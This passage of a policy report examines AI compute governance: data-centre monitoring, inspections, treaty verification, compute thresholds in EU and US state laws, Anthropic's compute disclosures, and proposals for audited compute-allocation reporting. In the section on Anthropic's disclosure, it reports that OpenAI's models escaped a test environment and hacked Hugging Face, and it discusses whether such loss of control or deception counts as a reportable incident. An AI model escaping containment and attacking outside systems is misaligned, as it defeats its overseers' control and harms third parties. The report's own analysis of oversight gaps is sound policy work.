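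Ansari thinks power monitoring can already be used for coarse detection. No published study gives its false-alarm rate for detecting AI training. A regulator could therefore use it to choose sites to investigate, but would have trouble defending a penalty based on it alone.

### Records from cloud providers

A company that rents out chips can learn about its customers' work without seeing their code or data. To bill customers and run its network, it already records which chips each one uses, how many, and for how long, and often records power use and network traffic too.

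These records convert directly into an estimate of training compute. At the speed in the example, one chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. The main uncertainty is what share of the chips' peak speed the customer gets. If it is between 30% and 50% instead of 40%, the same 69 million chip-hours correspond to 0.75 × 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. An error of 25% is small compared with the errors in estimates from satellite images, but it matters for a run close to a legal limit.

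The total also includes experiments, inference and failed runs. A customer could use 69 million chip-hours without training a model with 10^26 FLOP. A regulator that saw only the total would have to ask how the customer had used those hours.

Ansari rates provider records as currently deployable and identity checks, like those banks make, as near-term. Ansari also describes a proposal in which providers warn a regulator when a customer's chip-hours reach a set fraction of a threshold. A 2023 US executive order required cloud providers to verify foreign customers and to report when those customers trained large models, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a bill introduced in June 2026 that would let providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. The bill is much weaker than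 the revoked order because a provider could choose to report nothing.

Cloud records don't cover a developer that uses its own data centres, unless the developer agrees to share its workload logs. When a customer uses several providers, no single provider can add up all of its work, so a regulator or some other body must combine the providers' records to get a complete total.

### Telling training from inference

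Outsiders who know that a company has 100,000 busy chips still need other evidence to tell what the chips are doing. In pretraining, thousands of chips work on the same model and exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals, often for weeks. In inference, small groups of chips serve separate requests, and demand rises and falls with the number of users. An observer who can measure power, network traffic and the use of each chip's processor and memory can look for these patterns.

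Ansari reports that, in a cooperative setting, classifiers trained on records such as those of an MIT computing cluster recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested how accuracy changes when a customer tries to hide the work.

A classifier that identifies training runs with 95% accuracy will still produce many false alarms if training runs are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It will find 19 of the training runs but also flag 49 of the other jobs, so only 28% of its alarms will be correct. Checking 68 jobs is still far easier than checking 1,000, as long as someone can examine each one more closely.

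Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because generating attempts at tasks is the same operation as inference. A method tuned to recognise pretraining might therefore miss much of the training developers now use to improve their models. Ansari warns more generally that training and inference may become too similar for regulators to treat them separately.

Chips could also record their own activity. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are not secure against tampering. One proposal would add 10,000 small security blocks to each chip, each with about 40,000 transistors, for a total of 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Another proposal would put a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. This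 would be easier to protect, but the whole system would fail if the processor failed or someone compromised it.

Secure on-chip metering still requires R&D. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and another four years to put it into enough of the world's chips. If they began at the end of 2026, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

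### Inspection

An inspector inside a data centre can count the chips, read their serial numbers and check how they are connected. Ansari rates inspection as deployable now and notes that nuclear inspectors have done similar work for decades. The main weakness of inspection is that it takes a lot of labour. An inspector who visits only twice a year doesn't know what happens between visits.

Random sampling reduces the number of chips an inspector has to check. Suppose a company has a million chips and has secretly used 32,000 of them, or 3.2%, for a training run. If each chip kept a trustworthy record of its work, an inspector who checked 92 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one from that run, because 0.968^92 is about 0.05. The sample size needed depends on the share of chips used and hardly at all on how many chips the company has. A run that used 0.3% of the chips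 would need a sample of about 1,000.

Obtaining a trustworthy record is the difficult part. Under one proposal, the chip would regularly save a compact fingerprint of the model's weights during training. The developer would give inspectors saved copies of the model and a list of the data used to train it, and the inspectors would rerun short segments of the training to check that each copy leads to the next. This proof of training would show that the declared process produced the declared model. Ansari says the method still needs R&D, partly because researchers haven't yet found a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

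Inspectors can already do simpler checks, such as comparing the chips in a building with the owner's declaration. But whether an inspection is feasible depends on how much certainty the regulator wants. Ansari cites a framework for auditing AI companies in which the highest level of assurance combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. Its developers say that level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

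### Proposals for verifying a treaty

A government can order companies on its own territory to hand over records, but under an international agreement each country would want to verify what the others were doing. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for such agreements or for verifying them. They divide verification into making sure that known sites follow the rules, making sure that new chips go only to known sites, and finding existing chips at unknown sites.

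The table shows how many of the eight include some common methods, with Ansari's rating of the closest equivalent.

| Method | Proposals that include it | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 | Currently deployable |
| Registry of chip locations | 7 | Near-term |
| Monitoring of power use | 5 | Currently deployable for coarse detection |
| Limits on connections between chips | 5 | Near-term outside the chip, speculative on it |
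| Cryptographic proof of training | 4 | Requires R&D |
| Remote off-switches | 4 | Requires R&D |
| Identity checks by compute providers | 2 | Near-term |

Seven proposals rely on inspectors and seven on a registry, so a treaty could begin with these methods, which are available or nearly so. Identity checks are also nearly ready, but only two proposals include them, perhaps because knowing who a company's customers are matters less for a treaty between governments than for domestic regulation.

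Koopmanschap and Barten seem to disagree with Ansari about how close a workable treaty is. Ansari stresses that the methods a treaty needs most, such as on-chip metering and proof of training, are the least developed. Koopmanschap and Barten believe a combination of permanent inspectors, cameras, measurements and power cuts could already control the known sites. The difference is mostly about cost and intrusiveness. If inspectors can't verify what a site is doing, they can have it switched off, which is technically reliable but would make the treaty very unattractive to the country that owns the site. Better verification technology would let the site keep running.

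Koopmanschap and Barten consider unknown sites the hardest problem, yet two of the eight proposals include no method for finding them. How hard they are to find depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Four proposals would ban training above a set size. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP, which would take about 320 chips in a 90-day run. Al Ramiah and colleagues chose 10^25 (about 3,200 chips), and Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre each chose 10^27 (about 320,000 chips).

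Satellites can usually find sites of 10,000 chips or more, so they could help enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP but not one of 10^24 or 10^25. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that is still well below the 320,000 needed to reach 10^27 FLOP. At the two lower limits, a treaty would have to rely much more on sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence.

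Their analysis covers only technical feasibility. It doesn't address how the United States and China, for example, would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after one of them found a violation.

### Remaining gaps

Small sites become a bigger problem as training methods improve. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a capability that now requires a 90-day run on 32,000 chips will require fewer than 10,000 chips after about eight months and about 900 after two years. If efficiency rises threefold a year, the number will fall below 10,000 after 13 months. The newest and most capable models will probably still come from large sites, so outsiders can monitor the leading developers for longer than those who reach the same level later. This gives a regulator some time to prepare but doesn't stop the capability from spreading.

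Distributed training, in which chips at different sites work on one model, weakens the assumption that a large run needs a large site. Ansari cites startups that trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. By the 6ND rule, training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. These examples are far below the scale of the leading models, and it is unclear whether distributed training can reach that scale. If it can, observers will need to track owners and networks as well as buildings.

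Any method that starts from a company's or country's own list of chips can miss undeclared chips. Tracking new chips from the factory would gradually reduce this problem, because older chips wear out and become obsolete. But this works only while a few companies make all the advanced chips, and China is investing heavily in its own production. A country that makes its own chips can also refuse to share production figures or to add security features designed abroad.

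Monitoring also gives more people access to sensitive information. A developer's chip-hours and network traffic can reveal when it started a large run and how it divides its work, which would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. Ansari describes methods that would let a company prove particular facts, such as that a run stayed below a limit, without disclosing the rest, but most of them still need years of development. Until then, regulators have to decide how much detail they need. A quarterly total for each large customer exposes fairly little and may be enough to find companies approaching a threshold. Finding a run that a company wants to conceal could require continuous data on power and network traffic, which would also expose much more about companies that aren't hiding anything.

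## Training-compute thresholds in law, and what they catch and miss

Several governments already use the size of a training run to decide which AI developers must give them information. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, above which a developer has special legal duties. Enforcing one takes far less effort than monitoring data centres, because the regulator needs only one number for each model. But regulators may no longer be able to use this number to identify the most capable or most dangerous models.

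### How a threshold works

The developer normally estimates the training compute itself. Before training, it can apply the 6ND rule to the planned model, or multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. If the total will pass the threshold, the developer has to tell a regulator and meet other duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities, protecting its weights from theft and reporting accidents.

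Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on which compute the developer has to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 1.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^24 to have other models write training text. Pretraining and reinforcement learning total 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The model crosses the threshold only if the developer also has to count the compute used to write the training text, which brings the total to 1.15 × 10^25.

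The EU AI Act says that the total should include pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler left later training out of their rule because it used little compute in 2024, because researchers had fitted scaling laws to pretraining compute alone, and because many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep recalculating the total. But they also cited estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, so their rule can miss large improvements that take little compute.

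### The American order and the EU AI Act

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required companies to notify the government of any planned or ongoing training that would use more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what they found in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

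The order also covered clusters with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, whatever their owners used them for. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one. That was low enough to cover GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, while the American threshold was almost five times GPT-4's estimated training compute. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

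A developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption by arguing that the model is not dangerous. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are equivalent, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of business users.

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to count training compute. Developers should estimate the total before a large pretraining run begins, with an allowed error of up to 30%. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which hardly any ordinary fine-tuning would exceed.

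### The American state laws

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which is narrower and less strict but sets the same compute threshold.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, or a large frontier developer if its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. It notes that the state still has to decide which companies the policy should cover.

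New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) details New York's law, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | 10^26 | Revoked | Notify the government of training, security measures and test results |
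| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Notify the Commission, evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Starts in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Modelled on California's | Starts in January 2027 | Similar, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

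All of these laws rely on the developer to calculate its own compute and report it honestly. The Illinois audits will be the strongest routine check on what companies say, but they don't begin until 2028. The Commission can evaluate models itself, and California protects employees who report problems.

The laws also differ in how much they reveal about internal models. The American order went furthest, requiring companies to report training runs they were only planning. The EU's notice can also arrive before training ends. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a legal analysis which found that the EU AI Act applies, with narrow exceptions, to systems a company uses internally, but says nobody has worked out in detail how its duties should operate for those systems.

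Under SB 53, large developers confidentially send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer doesn't have to publish its report on a new frontier model until it releases the model. With internal models two or three months ahead of public ones, these company-written summaries may be the only information the state gets during that time.

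### The federal bills of late 2026

Congress had three serious AI proposals before it in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them mainly by who tests the models and what the government can do with the results. It doesn't mention a compute threshold, though a bill can still use one to define which models it covers.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as release, which would address the gap in California's law. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow or the "inputs" to developing frontier models. Compute is an obvious input, so the bill could lead to compute limits even if coverage didn't depend on compute. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18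 months to begin.

As introduced in July, the third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, bases a developer's duties on its size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the November revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. A FLOP count for one model is a poor measure of that risk, since a company could automate its research with a model that took fairly little compute to train.

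### The argument for a cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a way to decide which models a regulator should examine more closely. Before a model is trained, a regulator can't test it or count its users, but the developer already knows roughly how much compute the training will take. A cloud provider can check that figure later without seeing the code. A developer could use less compute to stay under the threshold, but this normally makes the model worse. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold also leaves small developers alone.

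They think a large training run should lead to a notice and then to tests, and that the test results, rather than compute, should determine which safeguards a model needs. A regulator could require some precautions in the meantime, as long as it could lift any that turned out to be unnecessary.

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and depends on how people use a model. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but they reply that Hooker overlooks how limited the threshold's purpose is.

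If crossing the threshold leads only to a notice and some tests, catching a harmless model takes up some of the developer's staff time, while missing a dangerous one leaves it without scrutiny. This is a reason to set the threshold low, and it also means that missed models weaken the case for thresholds more than false alarms do.

In a 2025 essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI still expected new capabilities to appear first among the developers that spend the most on compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised lawmakers to allow for replacing the metric as well as changing the number.

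### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, Anthropic said that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's version, which adds that some took far less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to Kaplan, whose article appeared the same day.

The statement covers only released models, and "most" means some could be above 10^26. Anthropic didn't say which models were above or below that level. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish clarified that the count includes post-training, so a large hidden RL run doesn't explain the low figure. It is less clear whether Anthropic also counted the compute it used to generate synthetic data, as the EU would require.

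McCandlish thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. Regulators should therefore also look at what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research.

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10^26 FLOP a starting point, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Lowering the threshold changes nothing for a rival whose models already take more than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish admitted that Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training figures.

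McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 compute threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In that incident, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold".

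That phrase could refer to the compute threshold or to the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Under SB 53, loss of control over a frontier model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a hack of a company's servers normally causes neither. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even with a threshold of 10^25, OpenAI might therefore not have had to report the incident.

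California's proposals go beyond the compute threshold. In November 2026 the state recommended wider incident reporting, baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout development, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

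### Outside estimates of Claude's training compute

The most detailed outside estimate comes from Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in backslashN's thread. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and revised this after the disclosure. The old guess assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. The new one assumes 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion. By the 6ND rule:

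old guess: 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

new guess: 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The compute estimate fell by a factor of four, but Nesov's hardware estimate only halved, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because Nesov now assumes that Anthropic trained with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. Most chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, but the laws count each operation equally. A developer that switched to 8-bit arithmetic could therefore cross a threshold without using more chips.

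Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5 were probably below 10^26, while Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 were above it. If so, the threshold still catches Anthropic's largest models but misses many of the ones just behind them. These are informal guesses, and the earlier guess was at least three times too high for any model below the threshold. But outsiders have little other evidence about Claude's training compute, and Anthropic's statement is consistent with the revised figures.

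SB 53 would still require Anthropic to publish a safety framework if the company had trained any model above 10^26 FLOP, because that duty applies to the developer. The duties to report on new models and on incidents apply only to frontier models. A model trained with 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP would fall outside those reporting duties even if it had been the best in the world at release.

### How better methods erode a fixed threshold

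If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take C / g^t after t years. The table shows how the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would fall under three of the earlier estimates of g.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years | Months until it takes 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 |
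| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 |

Lowering the threshold tenfold therefore keeps a given level of capability above it for about ten months to two years longer. If an Opus 4 model did take 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, then with a sixfold yearly efficiency gain, a developer could match it with less than 10^25 FLOP about 13 months later.

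The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has already become less effective. GPT-4 is above it, but DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 are well below it, even though they score at least 20 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index. Neither would trigger the presumption of systemic risk, although the Commission could still designate them. Anthropic's proposed threshold would also miss them.

If the leading developers keep training larger models, a regulator that wants to catch only the newest and most capable ones could raise the threshold over time. But to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, including those from developers behind the leaders, a regulator has to lower the threshold as fast as training methods improve.

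Heim and Koessler give reasons for both lowering and raising a threshold. Better methods make smaller training runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it. But they also bring more developers with modest budgets above any fixed threshold, so oversight costs more. The regulator can raise the threshold if tests show that models of a certain size are safe, or if society gets better at withstanding attacks.

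backslashN argues that the disclosure is bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring compute. The Plan A proposal would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that governments were already watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, that assumption fails sooner. Nesov replies that the effect depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and Anthropic's newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency then improved sixfold each year, the requirement would fall below 10^25 FLOP in early 2028.

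### Gains that a count of FLOP misses

Compute thresholds are harder to adjust for changes in how developers use compute than for a steady gain in efficiency. Epoch AI notes that if only pretraining methods were improving, governments could update the threshold from time to time. But RL, distillation and other methods turn compute into capability at different rates, and the rates depend on how a developer combines the methods.

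OpenAI's o1 shows that reinforcement learning can improve a model substantially with little extra compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, and that the reasoning training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer. Epoch AI judges that the same amount of extra pretraining would have made almost no difference.

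DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved its AIME score from 10% to 71% during RL that used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. A developer that had finished a pretraining run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP could add RL in the same proportion and stay below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

In 2025, the compute used for reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning (RL), was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If RL compute starts at 10% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, it overtakes pretraining in about five months. Growth that fast can't last long, but RL may already account for a large share of training compute. If so, a threshold that counts only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler proposed, could miss much of the compute used to train a model.

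Thresholds can miss much of the compute behind a distilled model, because distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. At the same ratio, a student of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but far below California's. Epoch AI says governments usually count only the student's training, though the student also depends on the compute used to train the teacher and produce its outputs.

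The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 tried to close this gap by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That rule works when a company distils its own model, but if a foreign developer distils a rival's model through ordinary paid access, the regulator has to find out that it happened.

Generating the synthetic training text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, by Epoch AI's estimate. The EU counts this compute toward its threshold, but the American order didn't. The EU's rule still leaves difficult cases, such as models that filter training data or build practice tasks for other models. Epoch AI also says the rules don't count the compute used to train separate reward models, which developers may use to score a model's attempts during RL.

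More compute at inference can make a model more capable without extra training. Ansari points out that the EU AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code all leave inference compute out. In Ansari's example, an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered once might need only 10^24 if it could reason at length or make many attempts. The earlier evidence on token budgets suggests that extra inference can replace training for some tasks but not others, so the hundredfold reduction doesn't apply generally. Tools add to the problem, since a coding agent can do much more than the same model in a chat window.

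Ansari wants regulators to keep training thresholds as a first screen and add duties that apply when a model is running. Some commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 methods for monitoring, checking or restricting inference. None of the methods is adequate against a capable state that runs its own models. Anyone with an open-weight model can also remove its built-in safeguards or run it on hardware that no provider monitors.

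### Lower and moving thresholds

A threshold of 10^25 would cover more of the models that Anthropic says the current rules miss, but it would also cover many others. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, compared with 45 to 148 above 10^26.

These forecasts came before Anthropic's disclosure. If other developers also use less compute than outsiders think, both ranges are too high. Even so, the lower threshold would probably catch only two or three times as many models as the higher one, because developers that can afford 10^25 FLOP can often afford 10^26.

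A threshold that fell sixfold each year would keep up with efficiency gains, but it would soon affect people nobody intended to regulate. If it started at 10^26 in December 2026, it would fall to 2.8 × 10^24 two years later. Isambard-AI, the British research machine, could complete a run of that size in about two weeks at 40% of its full speed. A year after that, the threshold would fall to 4.6 × 10^23, and Isambard-AI could cross it in two and a half days.

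The regulator also needs the power to change the threshold. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new law, and the AI Act mentions better algorithms as a reason to. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Each tenfold cut in the threshold lasts 15 months, and a slow legislature could spend most of that time debating it.

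### Relative thresholds

A threshold could instead be set relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date would catch 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. This would keep the workload steady even if the size of training runs changes.

The rule would cover Anthropic's models poorly. Epoch AI's highest estimate is 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, which would put the threshold at a tenth of that, 9.4 × 10^25. An Opus 4 model at 7.3 × 10^25 would be exempt. If one company then trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and exempt almost every other current model, though none of them had become less capable.

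Developers also keep their training-compute totals secret, so they couldn't know whether they were above a relative threshold unless the regulator collected everyone's figures and published the resulting threshold. Publishing it would reveal roughly how large the leader's biggest run was.

### Company size and capability

Some newer proposals base coverage mainly on the developer. One is SB 27, which a California senator introduced on December 8, 2026. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes and supports the bill. It would apply to a company that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous 12 months and had trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. Its limits would then cover the company's research as a whole, including experiments and AI agents.

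That trigger would almost certainly catch OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and perhaps a few others. Anthropic now spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute alone, so a more efficient training run wouldn't bring its spending down anywhere near the limit. Spending is also a better test than the $500 million in revenue that California and New York use, because a new company can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it sells anything.

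A spending test misses developers that follow the leaders while spending much less. The growth rate given earlier implies that Anthropic spent around $7 billion on compute in 2025. MiniMax and Zhipu AI together spent less than a tenth as much, so each probably spent less than $1 billion. A regulator worried about anyone who can build a capable hacking model would need another way to find such developers.

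A threshold based on capability tests would come closest to what regulators care about. One version would cover any model that scores within a set number of points of the best public score on an index. If that best score rises by 14 points a year, a seven-point margin would cover models that match the best public model of six months earlier, whatever they cost to train. That margin would probably have covered Kimi K2.5, which was two points behind GPT-5 five months after GPT-5 came out.

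But a model can't be tested before it exists. AISI's experiments showed that the result also depends on the tester's token budget. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could test with a small budget and report a low score. The regulator would have to set the test conditions or run the tests itself, which takes staff and access that most governments don't have.

The methods work better together than alone. A spending test identifies the large companies before they train anything, and can cover all their internal models. A low compute threshold finds smaller developers attempting large training runs. Capability tests then determine which models need strict safeguards, including models below the compute threshold that are unexpectedly capable.

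A low threshold is practical only if the requirements it triggers are light. Sending a short notice for each of 300 models would take developers little work, and a small office could read them all. Having a team of five test each model for a month would take 125 people working full-time for a year, so the regulator would have to choose which models to test.

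## Monitoring how companies divide their compute, and limits on pretraining loss

A developer can stay below a training threshold while spending heavily on experiments, synthetic data and AI agents that do research. Two proposals from late 2026 cover the developer's work as a whole. Under one, companies would report how they divide their compute between research, safety work and customers. Under the other, they would agree not to train models with a pretraining loss below a set level. Supporters present both as tools for pacing, which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability.

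### What Anthropic has reported

On September 17, 2026, a few days after Amodei called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, Anthropic published figures on its own compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Anthropic also argues that how a developer allocates compute shows where it is focusing.

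EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that, in the week of July 13–20, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development (R&D) compute and AI-driven R&D took about 12%. A large training run that starts or ends during such a short period could change every share. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers agree to pace their work.

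Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of this went to R&D, and less than a third to serving customers. If R&D took 70% of the total and the July week was typical, safety work used about 4% of Anthropic's compute.

### A scheme for verified disclosures

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a four-step scheme to make such figures regular and trustworthy. Both work with the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and recommends policy.

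First, the company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip type and chip-hours used. For an R&D job, the log also records the owner, the code and the datasets. For inference, it records the model, the number of tokens, the account that made the request and whether the output feeds into training. The log also includes a transcript of the inference unless the company has promised the user not to keep one. Links between entries show which AI agent started a job and which other jobs that job started, so an auditor could trace an experiment back to the agent that launched it.

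Second, the company classifies each job as capabilities work or something else, using a mixture of AI and human reviewers. It then converts the chip-hours into a common unit and adds them up. The conversion rates affect the result. If a company does research on 50,000 fast chips and serves customers with 50,000 chips that are half as fast, research takes two-thirds of its computing power but half of its chip-hours before conversion. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion rates.

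Third, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that are not capabilities research. Fourth, an independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the scheme with an invented company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
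|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer inference that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| **All capabilities work** | **66%** | **20%** |
| Other customer inference | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Before pacing, work outside capabilities takes 4 of the 68 points spent on R&D, or about 6%, the same share that Anthropic reported for safety.

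About 70% of the freed compute goes to customers and the rest to safety research and misuse classifiers. Whether this is the best use is debatable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take extra compute for safety research from either its customers or its capabilities research. When full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking the compute from customers early on cuts the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one more percentage point. But the regulator in Gan's model is allowed to delay each new capability only until a deadline, which limits the benefit of slowing research. Someone who would accept a longer delay has more reason to prefer Dean and Larsen's approach.

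### How a company could cheat

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to get around it. They worry most that companies would use chips outside the log or label capabilities research as something else. A company could do either without an outright lie, so they want each report to state explicitly that the company did neither. They would first put these disclosures in the safety framework that California requires, then move them to financial reports or another channel where false statements carry real penalties.

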